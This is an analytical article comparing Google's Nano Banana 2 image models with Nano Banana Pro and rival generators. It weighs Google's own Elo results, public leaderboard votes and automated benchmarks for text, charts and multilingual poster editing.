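| Objects and environments | 1041 ± 7 | 1059 ± 9 | 1069 ± 14 |
| Doodle edits | 1080 ± 8 | 1043 ± 7 | 1098 ± 13 |

With up to five characters, Pro leads Nano Banana 2 by 32 points, so people should prefer Pro's result about 55% of the time. With up to 14 products, Pro's lead is 14 points, about the size of the margin of error. Nano Banana 2 is therefore a little weaker than Pro at crowded scenes, although Google advertised the same number of characters for both. The original Nano Banana scored 802 with several characters, and Nano Banana 2 should beat it in about 85% of comparisons, the largest gap between those two models in either the February or the June results.

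In June, Nano Banana 2 again led Pro at making pictures from scratch, this time by 62 points. Pro again led on objects and environments, by 18 points, so that advantage is small but probably real. Pro's February lead with several input images did not reappear, as the two models scored 1045 and 1044. Google allowed up to five input images in June instead of three and presumably changed the prompts too, so the earlier gap may have depended on which pictures people had to combine.

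In February, a Google model had the top score in all nine categories. In June, OpenAI's newer model led in 11 of 13. Google lists it as "GPT 2 Response API Low", which is presumably GPT Image 2 at its low quality setting. Pro kept first place for scenes with several characters, and Tencent's Hunyuan v3 led in stylization. Google deserves some credit for publishing a table in which its own models mostly lose. The results also show how much first place depends on which competitors are included, and Google chooses the competitors, the prompts and the human judges.

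### An outside test of character consistency

In *Nano Banana 2 vs Nano Banana Pro Comparison*, a reviewer for the technology site Beebom tested both models on character design. One task was to show a character looking happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful. The reviewer found that Nano Banana 2 kept the character consistent in every picture and drew the expressions better than Pro. For a full-body anime character sheet of a female samurai, the reviewer preferred Nano Banana 2's red accents, detailed armor and more emotive close-ups, and found that the character stayed consistent from several angles.

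Beebom concluded that Nano Banana 2 was better than Pro in almost all areas, but the two models tied in Google's scores for character editing in both February and June.

The results may differ because the tasks were different. The samurai sheet was a new picture made from a written prompt, and Nano Banana 2 also came out ahead in Google's tests of new pictures from prompts. Google's character category measures edits, which have to preserve a person already in the user's picture. Several of the reviewer's reasons, such as the red accents and the armor, are also about how the picture looks, not whether the character stays the same.

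Google's scores deserve more weight on this question, even though Google tested its own product. The reviewer was one person who judged a handful of pictures without scoring them and already knew what Google claimed. Neither test measures how often an edit noticeably changes a face, which is what someone retouching a family photograph would most want to know.

### The weaknesses Google admits

A high Elo rating means that a model does better than its competitors, but all of them may still do a task badly. A person comparing two failed edits still has to choose one, or call it a tie if the test allows ties. In June, for example, Nano Banana 2 scored 37 points higher than Pro on doodle edits, so it should win about 55% of comparisons with Pro. Yet Google DeepMind lists doodle edits among Nano Banana 2's weaknesses.

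The other weaknesses Google lists, including character likeness, left-right placement, and 3D reasoning, affect ordinary requests. A user might ask for a lamp to the left of a sofa and get it on the right, or ask to see the room from the doorway and get furniture that no longer matches the floor plan.

Neither the February nor the June results have a separate category for left and right or for 3D reasoning. Errors in these areas affect the results only to the extent that the judges notice them and care about them more than the rest of the picture.

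The list of weaknesses is not much help in choosing between models, because Google DeepMind used the same list, word for word, in Lite's model card. Lite scored 90 to 95 points lower than Nano Banana 2 on doodle edits and 69 to 83 points lower with several characters, depending on whether it used thinking. Google apparently uses the list as a general warning for this line of models rather than adjusting it to each model's results.

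### Nano Banana 2.1 and the accuracy of infographics

Google compared the models again in October 2026, when it released Nano Banana 2.1. The scores appear in *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan). Google built the update on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer language model, and moved the knowledge cutoff from January 2025 to March 2026.

Nano Banana 2.1 improved most at keeping several characters consistent. It scored 1106, 128 points more than Nano Banana 2, so people should prefer its result about 68% of the time. That puts Nano Banana 2 at 978, down from 1103 in June, probably because Google used different competitors and prompts.

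In mask editing, the user outlines an area and the model should change nothing outside it. Nano Banana 2.1 scored 1049 on this task, 84 points above Nano Banana 2 and 122 above Pro. Those leads correspond to winning about 62% of comparisons with Nano Banana 2 and 67% with Pro. Nano Banana 2 was 38 points ahead of Pro, nearly the same as its lead on doodle edits in June.

新智元 also reported that Nano Banana 2.1 beat Pro in every category of Google's comparison, even with thinking turned off. Google's results supported choosing Pro for certain edits in February, but by October they no longer did for users with access to 2.1.

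The article includes two users' experiments that fit these scores. One user had the model draw a banknote with a portrait of an old philosopher, then asked for a new serial number, a banana held like a telephone and a banner along the bottom. The philosopher's robe and beard didn't change. Another user supplied a photograph of a fashion model and pictures of five items of clothing and accessories, and asked for six scenes. The face, clothes, bag and earrings stayed the same in all six, and each scene took only one attempt. People tend to share their successes, so these examples don't show how often such edits fail.

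Nano Banana 2.1 images cost half as much as Nano Banana 2 images, with a 1K image now at $0.034. Google raised its other charges at the same time, from $0.50 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $3 to $7.50 per million tokens of text and thinking. A 1K image with a thousand tokens of thinking still costs less than before, about $0.04 instead of $0.07.

For infographics, Google published scores from its automatic rater, which grades factual accuracy. Nano Banana 2.1 scored 0.521, Pro 0.265 and Nano Banana 2 0.179. In February, Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search had been level with Pro on infographics, but here it scored about a third lower. The prompts may have differed, and 新智元 doesn't report whether Nano Banana 2 had search turned on this time. Still, this result would be expected if people comparing infographics partly choose the one that looks better. It also supports Google's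 advice at the launch to use Pro when a picture has to be as factually accurate as possible.

新智元 interpreted the rise to 0.521 as a sign that the updated model will make far fewer mistakes in educational pictures. That is plausible, since the model has more recent knowledge and can search for text and pictures before it draws. But the score has no stated unit. If it is the share of infographics, or of individual facts, that the rater found correct, nearly half were still wrong. Google still lists factual accuracy among the model's weaknesses.

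## Public votes on image leaderboards

Public leaderboards let people outside Google compare the models, a check on the company's own tests. In February 2026, voters agreed with Google that Nano Banana 2 was better than Nano Banana Pro at making new pictures and about as good at editing. By November, Nano Banana 2 was well behind newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and others.

### How people vote

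Anyone can vote on Arena. Visitors type their own prompts and learn the names of the two models only after voting, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which is closely related to Elo, so a gap between two scores means much the same as it does in Elo.

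Arena analyzed more than 4 million of the visitors' prompts and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 10% for 3D images. Others were for art, cartoons, portraits, commercial designs or pictures containing text, and many fit more than one category. Around 15%, such as requests for a video or a plain-text résumé, were unsuitable for comparing image models. When Arena removed these, strong models' scores rose and weak models' scores fell, because votes on such prompts do little to distinguish better models from worse ones.

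Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its image leaderboard in 2024 with more than 45,000 votes, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. *Image Generators in the Arena*, in The Batch, reported that the company, rather than the voters, supplied the prompts.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* now combines public votes from before January 1, 2026 with blind votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Nano Banana 2 came out after that date, so its current editing score must come from the panel alone.

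Both leaderboards are more open than Google's tests, for which the company did not publish how many judges or prompts it used. But AI companies have some influence on Arena. They pay it for evaluations, and they can test unreleased models there under codenames, as Google did with the original Nano Banana. A company can enter several versions and release the one that voters like best. This favors models that suit the tastes of Arena's visitors, and when the versions are close, the winner's score may be partly due to luck.

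### Scores at the launch

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported the first results from both leaderboards. On Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, Nano Banana 2 ranked first with 1,280 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with 1,248 and Pro with 1,238. These scores predict that people will prefer its picture to GPT Image 1.5's about 55% of the time and to Pro's about 56%.

In editing, GPT Image 1.5 had 1,407 points, Nano Banana 2 with web search had 1,401, and Pro had 1,398. The newsletter called Nano Banana 2's score preliminary because it came from about 3,000 votes, compared with about 50,000 for GPT Image 1.5. Arena's editing leaderboard of February 25, 2026 has the same scores but lists 10,430 votes for Nano Banana 2 and 225,401 for GPT Image 1.5. The newsletter may have taken its counts from the text-to-image leaderboard, where GPT Image 1.5 had 41,719 votes that month, according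 to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026).

Even with the higher counts, the editing scores are too close to rank the three models. Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5 were 6 points apart, but their margins of error, 7 and 4 points respectively, combine to about 8. Nano Banana 2 and Pro were even closer, at 3 points apart.

Nano Banana 2's lead in text-to-image is more convincing. It was 32 points ahead of GPT Image 1.5, and its margin of error was probably about 10 points if it had only about 3,000 votes there.

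On Artificial Analysis, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,264 for generating new images, between GPT Image 1.5 at 1,268 and Nano Banana Pro at 1,220. In editing it was third with 1,233, behind GPT Image 1.5 at 1,268 and Pro at 1,250. By those scores, people should prefer Pro's edit to Nano Banana 2's about 52% of the time.

### Comparison with Google's results

The gap between the same two models can be roughly compared across leaderboards. This table shows Nano Banana 2's lead in points at launch, with a minus sign where it was behind. Google's figures are for the model without thinking or search.

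| Comparison | Google's tests | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures, against Pro | +52 | +42 | +44 |
| New pictures, against GPT Image 1.5 | +26 | +32 | −4 |
| Editing, against Pro | −4 | +3 | −17 |
| Editing, against GPT Image 1.5 | +52 | −6 | −35 |

Public votes largely agree with Google's own results against Pro. For new images, all three sources imply that people would choose Nano Banana 2 over Pro about 56% or 57% of the time. In editing, the two models were level in Google's general category and on Arena, and Pro was slightly ahead on Artificial Analysis.

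Against OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, however, Nano Banana 2 should win about 57% of the time in Google's general editing category but only about 45% of the time on Artificial Analysis. Google may have used prompts that suited its own model, or run OpenAI's model at a lower quality setting. Artificial Analysis used the high setting, while Google's June tests apparently used the low one for the successor to GPT Image 1.5. Google's tests are therefore more useful for comparing its own models than for comparing them with OpenAI's.

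### How early ratings change

Nano Banana 2 had also briefly been first on Artificial Analysis. Aigazine's *Google's Nano Banana 2 Claims #1 Text-to-Image Spot* reported a score of 1,272 from 2,721 samples, four points more than GPT Image 1.5. Nano Banana 2 then fell to second place with 1,264, while GPT Image 1.5 stayed at 1,268.

The two models were effectively tied before and after the change, even though one set of scores led to a headline about Google taking first place. A four-point lead implies winning about 50.6% of comparisons, and models with around 2,700 samples on Artificial Analysis now have margins of error of 9 or 10 points.

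More votes reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. On Arena's April 9, 2026 leaderboard for photorealistic pictures, a model with 3,188 votes had a margin of error of 10 points, and one with 343,340 votes had a margin of 4. Three models near the top scored 1,248, 1,245 and 1,243. Arena gave each of them a possible rank from second to fourth, which is more informative than a single position.

Scores sometimes move by more than their margins. On LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), a new OpenAI model, presumably GPT Image 1.5, had 1,264 points in mid-December, with a margin of 7. By February, GPT Image 1.5 had 1,248. The margin covers only chance in the votes already cast, and later voters may use different prompts or see the model against different opponents.

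In April 2026, *A new top banana* (2026), a page on a Duke University website, reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT Image 2, led Arena by more than 240 points. A lead that size would mean winning about 80% of comparisons. By the summer, GPT Image 2 had 1,386 points and the fifth-placed model had 1,250, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* in The Batch. Its lead over second place was therefore at most 136 points. Either the April figure was wrong or much of the early lead had disappeared.

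A change in who votes can affect rankings more than a shortage of votes. In about June 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* still relied on public votes, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was third with 1,265 points and Nano Banana 2 was fourth with 1,255. On a later version of the leaderboard, from around September, Nano Banana 2 was sixth and HiDream's model was 28th, 104 points behind it. HiDream's model was new in June, so part of its fall may be its early score settling. But Artificial Analysis had probably moved this leaderboard to the paid panel too, and the panel's preferences seem to have been quite different from the public's.

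Nano Banana 2 was 10 points behind GPT Image 1.5 in June but 19 points ahead in the later ratings, a lead larger than the margin of error.

### Rankings in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst leads all five of these recent leaderboards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes Sunburst as a premium model with tighter control over edits, and the related model Flare as the default for most uses. The Artificial Analysis rankings are from around September 2026, before the release of Nano Banana 2.1.

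| Leaderboard | Leader | Nano Banana 2.1 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, editing, November 16 | 1,519 | 9th (1,427) | below 15th | 19th |
| Arena, commercial design, November 21 | 1,420 | 9th (1,318) | 13th (1,266) | 21st |
| Arena, art, November 29 | 1,422 | 13th (1,274) | below 15th | 23rd |
| Artificial Analysis, new pictures | 1,195 | not listed | 6th (1,124) | 11th (1,100) |
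| Artificial Analysis, editing | 1,181 | not listed | 8th (1,108) | 13th (1,099) |

In Arena's commercial design category, which covers logos, packaging and advertisements, people are expected to prefer Sunburst's picture to Nano Banana 2's about 71% of the time, and to Nano Banana 2.1's about 64% of the time. On Arena's editing leaderboard, Sunburst is expected to beat Nano Banana 2.1 about 63% of the time. That leaderboard had more than 32 million votes across 64 models, so a shortage of votes is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

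In Arena's art category, Sunburst leads OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst by only four points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Nano Banana 2.1 is clearly behind both, 148 points below the leader.

Microsoft has also overtaken Google. On August 10, Microsoft AI announced in *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) that the model ranked second overall. By November 21, MAI-Image-2.6 was seventh in commercial design, two places above Nano Banana 2.1, and Microsoft's newer MAI-Image-2.7 was fifth.

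Nano Banana 2 has also lost much of its price advantage. In Arena's commercial design category, the median image cost $0.07 with Nano Banana 2 and $0.04 with Sunburst. Meta's Muse Image cost $0.01 and scored only 10 points lower than Nano Banana 2. But the comparison depends on settings, because Artificial Analysis ran Sunburst at its maximum setting, which costs about $0.21 per image.

Google's February results for its own models have held up. On Artificial Analysis, Nano Banana 2 leads Nano Banana Pro by 24 points for new pictures, about twice the combined margin of error. In editing it leads by 9, less than the margin, so the two are level. Nano Banana 2 should beat the original Nano Banana about 69% of the time with new pictures and 67% with edits, almost exactly what Google's February tests implied.

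### What voters can overlook

A vote records which picture someone preferred but not why. *A new top banana* attributed GPT Image 2's lead to its ability to plan a picture before drawing it. But Nano Banana 2 also has a thinking stage, and the votes can't show whether planning, sharper detail or better colors made the difference.

Voters also have many details to check. One sample prompt that Arena published describes a Danish village on a misty morning, with a chipped blue bicycle, a cat with mud on its fur, a cracked windowpane and a frayed scarf over a fence. A voter comparing two such pictures will probably notice the light and mood before the windowpane. Since photorealistic scenes are the most common kind of request, overall ratings depend heavily on this sort of judgment.

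Small spelling mistakes are easy to miss for the same reason. Another of Arena's sample prompts asks for an illustration with a Spanish quotation that ends in the word "sonreír". A picture without the accent could still win if its character and flowers were more attractive. On Arena's text rendering leaderboard of April 9, 2026, a Google model led with 1,292 points, 33 more than the next model. It was probably Nano Banana 2, which had led the overall leaderboard and would have had the fewest votes because it was the newest of Google's top models. The lead means people preferred its pictures when a prompt asked for text, but it doesn't measure the share of words spelled correctly.

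Invented facts are harder to catch because the voter has to know the subject. This may partly explain why voters on both public leaderboards preferred Nano Banana 2's new pictures to Pro's, while Google's automatic rater found its infographics less accurate than Pro's, though the prompts also differed.

Voters comparing edited images may not notice changes that nobody requested. OpenAI evidently thinks users care about such changes, since it quotes a customer who praised Flare for understanding "what not to change". But a single vote covers both fidelity and everything else about the result. If one model removes a stain neatly but slightly narrows the person's face, and another leaves a faint mark but keeps the face intact, many people will choose the first. An Arena visitor who uploads a photo of a relative may spot the change to the face, but a paid panelist looking at a stranger is less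 likely to.

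## Text, translation and page design in automated benchmarks

Automated benchmarks can catch small errors that voters overlook, because software checks each picture against a target text or a list of questions. In these tests, Nano Banana 2 copies supplied words almost as accurately as Nano Banana Pro. It falls further behind when it has to supply facts that the prompt leaves out. There is good evidence that it can edit text in many languages, but little evidence of how well it translates.

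### Why image models misspell words

Small drawing errors matter more in text than in objects such as leaves, because a slightly misshapen letter may look like a different letter. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the technical report on a competing image model, attributes distorted text to two common design choices.

Many image generators use a separate component, called a text encoder, to read the prompt. The encoder usually receives a word as one or a few tokens rather than as individual letters, and it turns those tokens into numbers that represent their meaning. The part of the model that draws works from these numbers. They are enough to draw a bicycle, but painting the word "bicycle" on a shop sign requires the exact letters in the right order, which the numbers may not represent clearly.

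The other is compression. Many generators produce a small, compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size. This loses some fine detail, which has little effect on a smooth sky but can make the thin strokes of a small letter blur or merge. HiDream's model works directly on pixels to avoid the problem. Google hasn't disclosed whether Nano Banana 2 uses either design.

Rewriting a prompt before generating the image can also introduce text errors. In *GEMS*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each prompt in more detail, a common way to get better pictures. With the open model Z-Image-Turbo, this cut the score for long English text from 0.912 to 0.571, where 1 is perfect. The rewritten prompts often didn't preserve words that the image model was supposed to copy exactly.

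*WeGenBench* (2026), another benchmark paper, identifies non-English characters and pictures with many separate pieces of text as particularly difficult for image models. Chinese characters can have many strokes in the space of one Latin letter. In Vietnamese, a single missing mark changes "mẹ" (mother) into "me" (tamarind).

### Four tasks in Google's demonstrations

Google presented text as one feature at the launch, but it involves at least four tasks:

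- drawing words that the prompt supplies;
- laying out a page, so that headings, paragraphs, charts and pictures fit together in the right places;
- translating text that is already in a picture;
- adapting the picture itself to another place, for example by changing the setting, the people or the products.

The wildlife sign in Raisinghani's launch post shows how they combine. The first prompt supplies the wording, "Native Wildlife: Please Observe from a Distance", and specifies delicate script below drawings of local birds and flowers. The model has to copy these seven words and fit them onto a small sign. The follow-up moves the sign to India, so the model has to find suitable Hindi wording and draw it in Devanagari script. It should also replace the European birds and flowers with Indian ones, since the sign is about native wildlife.

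Each step can fail independently. An image could have flawless lettering but unnatural Hindi, or a perfect translation but the wrong birds. Someone who doesn't read Hindi could check the setting and perhaps the birds, but not the wording.

Google's other demonstration is an app called Global Ad Localizer, which translates an advertisement into several languages. Fortin and Alessio wrote that the model adapts the visuals as well as the words. This makes layout harder, because a translated slogan may be much longer than the original and still has to fit beside the product. They described the model's text as more reliable than that of "previous Flash image models", so the comparison is with the original Nano Banana. Google gave no success rate with either demonstration.

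### Copying supplied text

LongText-Bench tests whether a model can draw longer passages of text from the prompt, across eight kinds of scene in English and Chinese. According to *UltraText Bench* (2026), a paper on a newer text benchmark, a vision-language model reads the words in each image, and software compares them with the target text.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on another image model, gives Nano Banana 2 scores of 0.981 in English and 0.949 in Chinese. *HiDream-O1-Image* gives almost the same English score, 0.980, but a higher Chinese score, 0.965. Nano Banana 2's average across the two languages in the Boogu report is also 0.965, so one of the papers may have its columns mixed up. Separate test runs could also explain the difference.

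Either way, the scores are high. If they roughly correspond to the share of words drawn correctly, a score of 0.98 means about one wrong word in 50. That is good enough for a draft, but someone would still have to proofread a poster before printing it.

High scores are no longer unusual, however. He et al. list 0.943 in English and 0.946 in Chinese for Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba. OpenAI's older GPT-Image 1 scored 0.956 in English but only 0.619 in Chinese, so the test can reveal that a model is weak in one language. It is less useful for ranking models that all score close to the maximum.

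According to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, LongText-Bench can also give a high score to an image whose lettering has obvious visual flaws, and it mainly measures accuracy on passages of under 100 characters. The fast version of Boogu's own model scored high despite noticeable defects in dense layouts. A vision-language model may also infer a badly drawn word from its context, as a human reader would, and mark it correct.

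Nano Banana 2 did less well on CVTG-2K, which tests pictures containing two to five separate pieces of text. *HiDream-O1-Image* reports that the model got about 79% of the words right and scored 0.89 on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. This suggests that many of the wrong words were only a letter or two off. Accuracy was higher with five pieces of text (80%) than with two (75%).

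### Slides, charts and posters

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on complete commercial designs: slides, webpages, posters, charts and scientific figures. The researchers, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, published the benchmark in March 2026. For each type of design, prompts test text, layout, attributes (such as color, shape and number) and knowledge.

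The benchmark has 400 prompts, each with 20 yes-or-no questions. The researchers based 300 of the prompts on real designs chosen from 1,819 candidates. These prompts are long and specific. One describes an infographic with exactly seven pink tiles in a row, each containing a different icon, above seven orange panels with headings and body text. One of its questions is whether the fourth tile contains a human head in profile with a brain-like pattern inside.

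Ten of the questions for each picture are easy and ten are hard. Easy questions cover basic layout and prominent features, while hard ones check fine details. An automatic judge answers them, and each set receives its own score:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of errors)

One error therefore lowers the score by 20 points out of 100, and five errors in a set of ten bring it to zero. The results below give the hard score first and the easy score second.

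| Type of design | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 73.8 / 95.8 | 82.2 / 94.8 | 40.8 / 89.2 |
| Webpages | 71.2 / 94.5 | 77.5 / 96.5 | 41.0 / 86.0 |
| Posters | 67.5 / 91.2 | 76.5 / 94.8 | 42.0 / 83.5 |
| Charts | 60.2 / 89.2 | 73.0 / 92.2 | 28.2 / 76.5 |
| Scientific figures | 69.5 / 92.0 | 74.2 / 90.0 | 27.8 / 72.8 |
| Average | 68.5 / 92.5 | 76.7 / 93.7 | 35.9 / 81.6 |

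Pro came first and Nano Banana 2 second among the 26 models. On easy questions they were nearly equal, and Nano Banana 2 was slightly ahead for slides and scientific figures. On hard questions, Pro led by 8.2 points on average.

A hard score of 68.5 corresponds to about 1.6 errors in ten questions, and Pro's 76.7 to about 1.2, so the scores shouldn't be read as percentages of correct answers. The actual error counts may be somewhat higher, because errors after the fifth don't lower the score further. By these estimates, Pro makes about four fewer errors in every ten pictures. That could matter to a company making hundreds of charts, but someone making a single slide might not notice it.

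Charts have the largest gap, at 12.8 points. In one chart question, the markers at a particular point on an axis must show the values 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12. Pro placed and labeled each correctly. An OpenAI model labeled them all 12, and Qwen-Image-2512 left the numbers out.

### Where Pro gains its lead

The results by ability explain more than the results by type of design:

| Ability | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Pro's lead on hard questions |
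|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.4 / 94.6 | 86.4 / 95.0 | 3.0 |
| Layout | 68.4 / 91.0 | 72.2 / 91.2 | 3.8 |
| Attributes | 57.4 / 91.6 | 65.6 / 92.2 | 8.2 |
| Knowledge | 64.6 / 93.0 | 82.6 / 96.2 | 18.0 |

Knowledge accounts for more than half of Pro's overall lead. Pro's 3-point lead in text means about one fewer error in every seven pictures. Each ability has only 100 prompts, and Li, Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so a gap that small may be due to chance.

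The text questions are demanding. One prompt asks for an infographic titled "6 Reasons to Get Up Early", with a paragraph under each reason. The judge must check whether "much-needed" is hyphenated and whether the words after it are in parentheses. Nano Banana 2 has a hard score of 83.4 on such questions, about twice GPT-Image-1.5's 40.4.

Knowledge prompts are shorter and deliberately omit facts. One is for a slide with a balanced chemical equation and a table of catalysts for "elephant toothpaste", a classroom experiment that produces a column of foam. The prompt doesn't mention that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, a fact needed to fill in the table sensibly.

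Another asks for a six-panel figure on medical testing. A disease affects 0.1% of people, a test detects 99% of cases, and 5% of healthy people test positive by mistake. The model has to work out the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

The answer is about 1.9%. A model could draw every letter neatly and still print the wrong number in the last panel.

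Pro's advantage here probably comes from its larger and stronger language model. The test settings may also have favored Pro, because Li, Zeng and colleagues used each model's defaults, which for Nano Banana 2 means minimal thinking. In Google's own tests, thinking and search together noticeably improved Nano Banana 2's infographics, so a developer who turns them on may see a smaller gap.

Attributes were Nano Banana 2's weakest area on hard questions, and results from He and colleagues suggest that counting is part of the reason. On GenEval2, a test of general pictures, Nano Banana 2 scored 97.0 for including the right objects and 95.1 for their attributes, but 83.7 for their positions and 76.4 for their number. A design with seven tiles and seven icons depends heavily on both position and number. The original Nano Banana scored lower on these two measures, with 70.2 for positions and 70.1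 for counting, but much higher for showing the requested actions, with 86.7 compared with Nano Banana 2's 56.1.

### How far to trust a Gemini judge

BizGenEval's judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, is a version of the language model on which Google based Nano Banana 2. The judge could therefore favor pictures from its own model family. It could also accept a factual error in a picture if both models learned the same error. The fixed checklist reduces this risk because the judge answers questions that people verified beforehand instead of giving a general assessment.

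Li, Zeng and colleagues compared the judge's answers with those of people experienced in visual design or data interpretation. They recruited 59 participants and removed nine who failed simple control questions. Each of the other 50 answered ten real questions about pictures from five models. The judge gave the same answer as the participants 90.88% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most answers are probably "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

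κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The Gemini judge scored 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was a worse judge, with 84.15% agreement and a kappa of 0.62, so the researchers had a reason to choose Gemini.

The check covered five models, including Pro but not Nano Banana 2, so it can't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict with Nano Banana 2's pictures. Disagreement on 9% of answers would also amount to nearly two questions on a 20-question checklist, while the two models differ by less than half an error per picture. Pro's lead is reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes with both models.

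The judge preferred Pro to Nano Banana 2 even though the judge and Nano Banana 2 are both based on Gemini 3 Flash, so favoritism toward a model with the same basis would not explain Pro's lead. Bias toward the Gemini family is a bigger concern in comparisons with OpenAI's models. Repeating the evaluation of GPT-Image-1.5 three times changed its hard score by only 0.1 point, which shows that the judge is consistent but does not rule out bias.

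### A second benchmark, from Alibaba

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen image models, trained its own judge instead of using Gemini. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that an evaluation relying on a single general-purpose model inherits that model's biases. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees labeled pictures without knowing which model had made them, and at least three experts reviewed each picture. The team used more than 130,000 of these labeled examples to train the judge, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

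The benchmark has 1,000 prompts in both Chinese and English, half of them short and half long. It scores each picture on up to 56 criteria, from edge clarity to text layout. A clear defect gets 0, an acceptable result 60 and an excellent one 100.

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Experts' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 65.23 | 9.10 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 59.82 | 59.59 | 8.71 |
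| Nano Banana Pro | 59.45 | 59.33 | 8.63 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 60.42 | 7.43 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 57.84 | 57.90 | 6.99 |

Nano Banana 2 scored slightly higher than Pro on all three measures, but the differences are too small to show that either model is better. Alibaba's own model came fifth, so Alibaba's judge doesn't seem to favor it much. The judge's ranking of all 18 models closely matched the experts' ranking, with a correlation of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, where 1 would mean the same order.

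The experts, however, found a much bigger difference between Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 1.5 than the judge did. This supports part of BizGenEval's result, in which both Google models were far ahead of GPT Image 1.5. A Gemini judge's bias toward its own family is unlikely to be the whole explanation if human experts also preferred Google's pictures.

Google's models were not particularly strong at spelling in Chinese. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro scored 73.35 for text accuracy with Chinese prompts, 11.4 points more than the average of about 62 for Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5. On text layout, or how the words are arranged, Nano Banana 2 scored 75.48 and Nano Banana Pro scored 72.51.

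The two benchmarks' results differ most on charts and other data graphics. Pro's charts were clearly better in BizGenEval, but Li, Hu and colleagues scored Nano Banana 2 at 71.97 and Pro at 61.34 for information visualization with Chinese prompts. The scoring methods may explain this. BizGenEval's chart prompts specify many details, and a picture loses points for each one it gets wrong. Alibaba's judge learned from people trained in art and gives extra credit for excellence, so an attractive, clear graphic could score highly despite a small error in the data. BizGenEval is the more relevant test for charts that have to show particular numbers.

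### Why Pro can lead here and trail in public votes

BizGenEval's results may seem to contradict the public leaderboards, where voters at launch preferred Nano Banana 2's new pictures to Pro's, because the two methods score different things. BizGenEval gives no credit for attractive lighting unless a question covers it, and it deducts points for every wrong label.

Many requests on Arena have no single correct result, while BizGenEval's prompts can run to 1,400 tokens and specify words, colors, arrows and positions. Even Pro failed a layout question about placing panel labels strictly inside the corner of each frame.

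Alibaba's benchmark fits this explanation. It mixes looks, creativity and accuracy, and its result falls in between, with the models tied.

These results give little reason to pay for Pro when making a greeting card or an advertising mockup with a short slogan. Pro's extra accuracy is more valuable for a chart, a lesson or a product diagram, especially when the user expects the model to fill in facts. Putting those facts in the prompt should narrow the gap, since Nano Banana 2 is much closer to Pro at copying text than at producing the right content.

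### Other scripts and translation

The most useful evidence on other scripts comes from *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), which tests edits to the words in posters. It uses 300 poster designs, each in 12 languages, including Arabic, Hebrew, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The picture and the requested edit stay the same across languages, so a drop in quality is likely to come from the language or its script.

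The tasks include replacing, inserting, deleting, moving and recoloring text. A judge model scores each result from 0 to 5 on whether it follows the instruction, has the right words, blends in and leaves the rest of the poster unchanged. It also scores the script, checking for missing accents, reversed letter order in right-to-left languages and mixed scripts. It first copies out the edited words and judges only those, so that other text in the poster doesn't affect the score.

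Nano Banana 2 had the highest average score of the 12 systems. It scored highest for the accuracy of the words and script, and its backgrounds were the closest to the originals when software compared the pixels. However, the judge rated the open model Step1X-Edit best at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The comparison included GPT-Image-1.5 but not Pro, so it doesn't show whether Pro is better at this task.

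Every system did worse in some languages than in others. Hebrew and Arabic were the hardest, and Dutch and Spanish the easiest. The systems often preserved the layout and background but got the letters wrong, which is a serious problem for someone who can't read the language. The researchers compared the judge with native speakers on 240 pictures, 20 per language, and found good agreement (weighted kappa 0.76). Only one speaker rated each picture, so the check is weak for any single language.

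Hindi is not among the 12 languages, although Google chose it for its demonstration. Bengali is the closest substitute, because its script also joins consonants and attaches vowel marks to them. *GlyphPrinter* (2026), which introduces a method for drawing accurate characters, also omits Hindi from its seven-language test.

*MULTITEXTEDIT* doesn't measure translation either. GPT-5.2 translated the posters' text in advance and native speakers corrected it, so the models only had to draw the wording given in the prompt. The paper mentions a separate benchmark, IMTBench, for translating text inside pictures. None of the benchmark results for Nano Banana 2 described here measures how often it chooses the right words when it does the translation itself, or how well it adapts a picture to another country. Google bases its claims about both on its own demonstrations.

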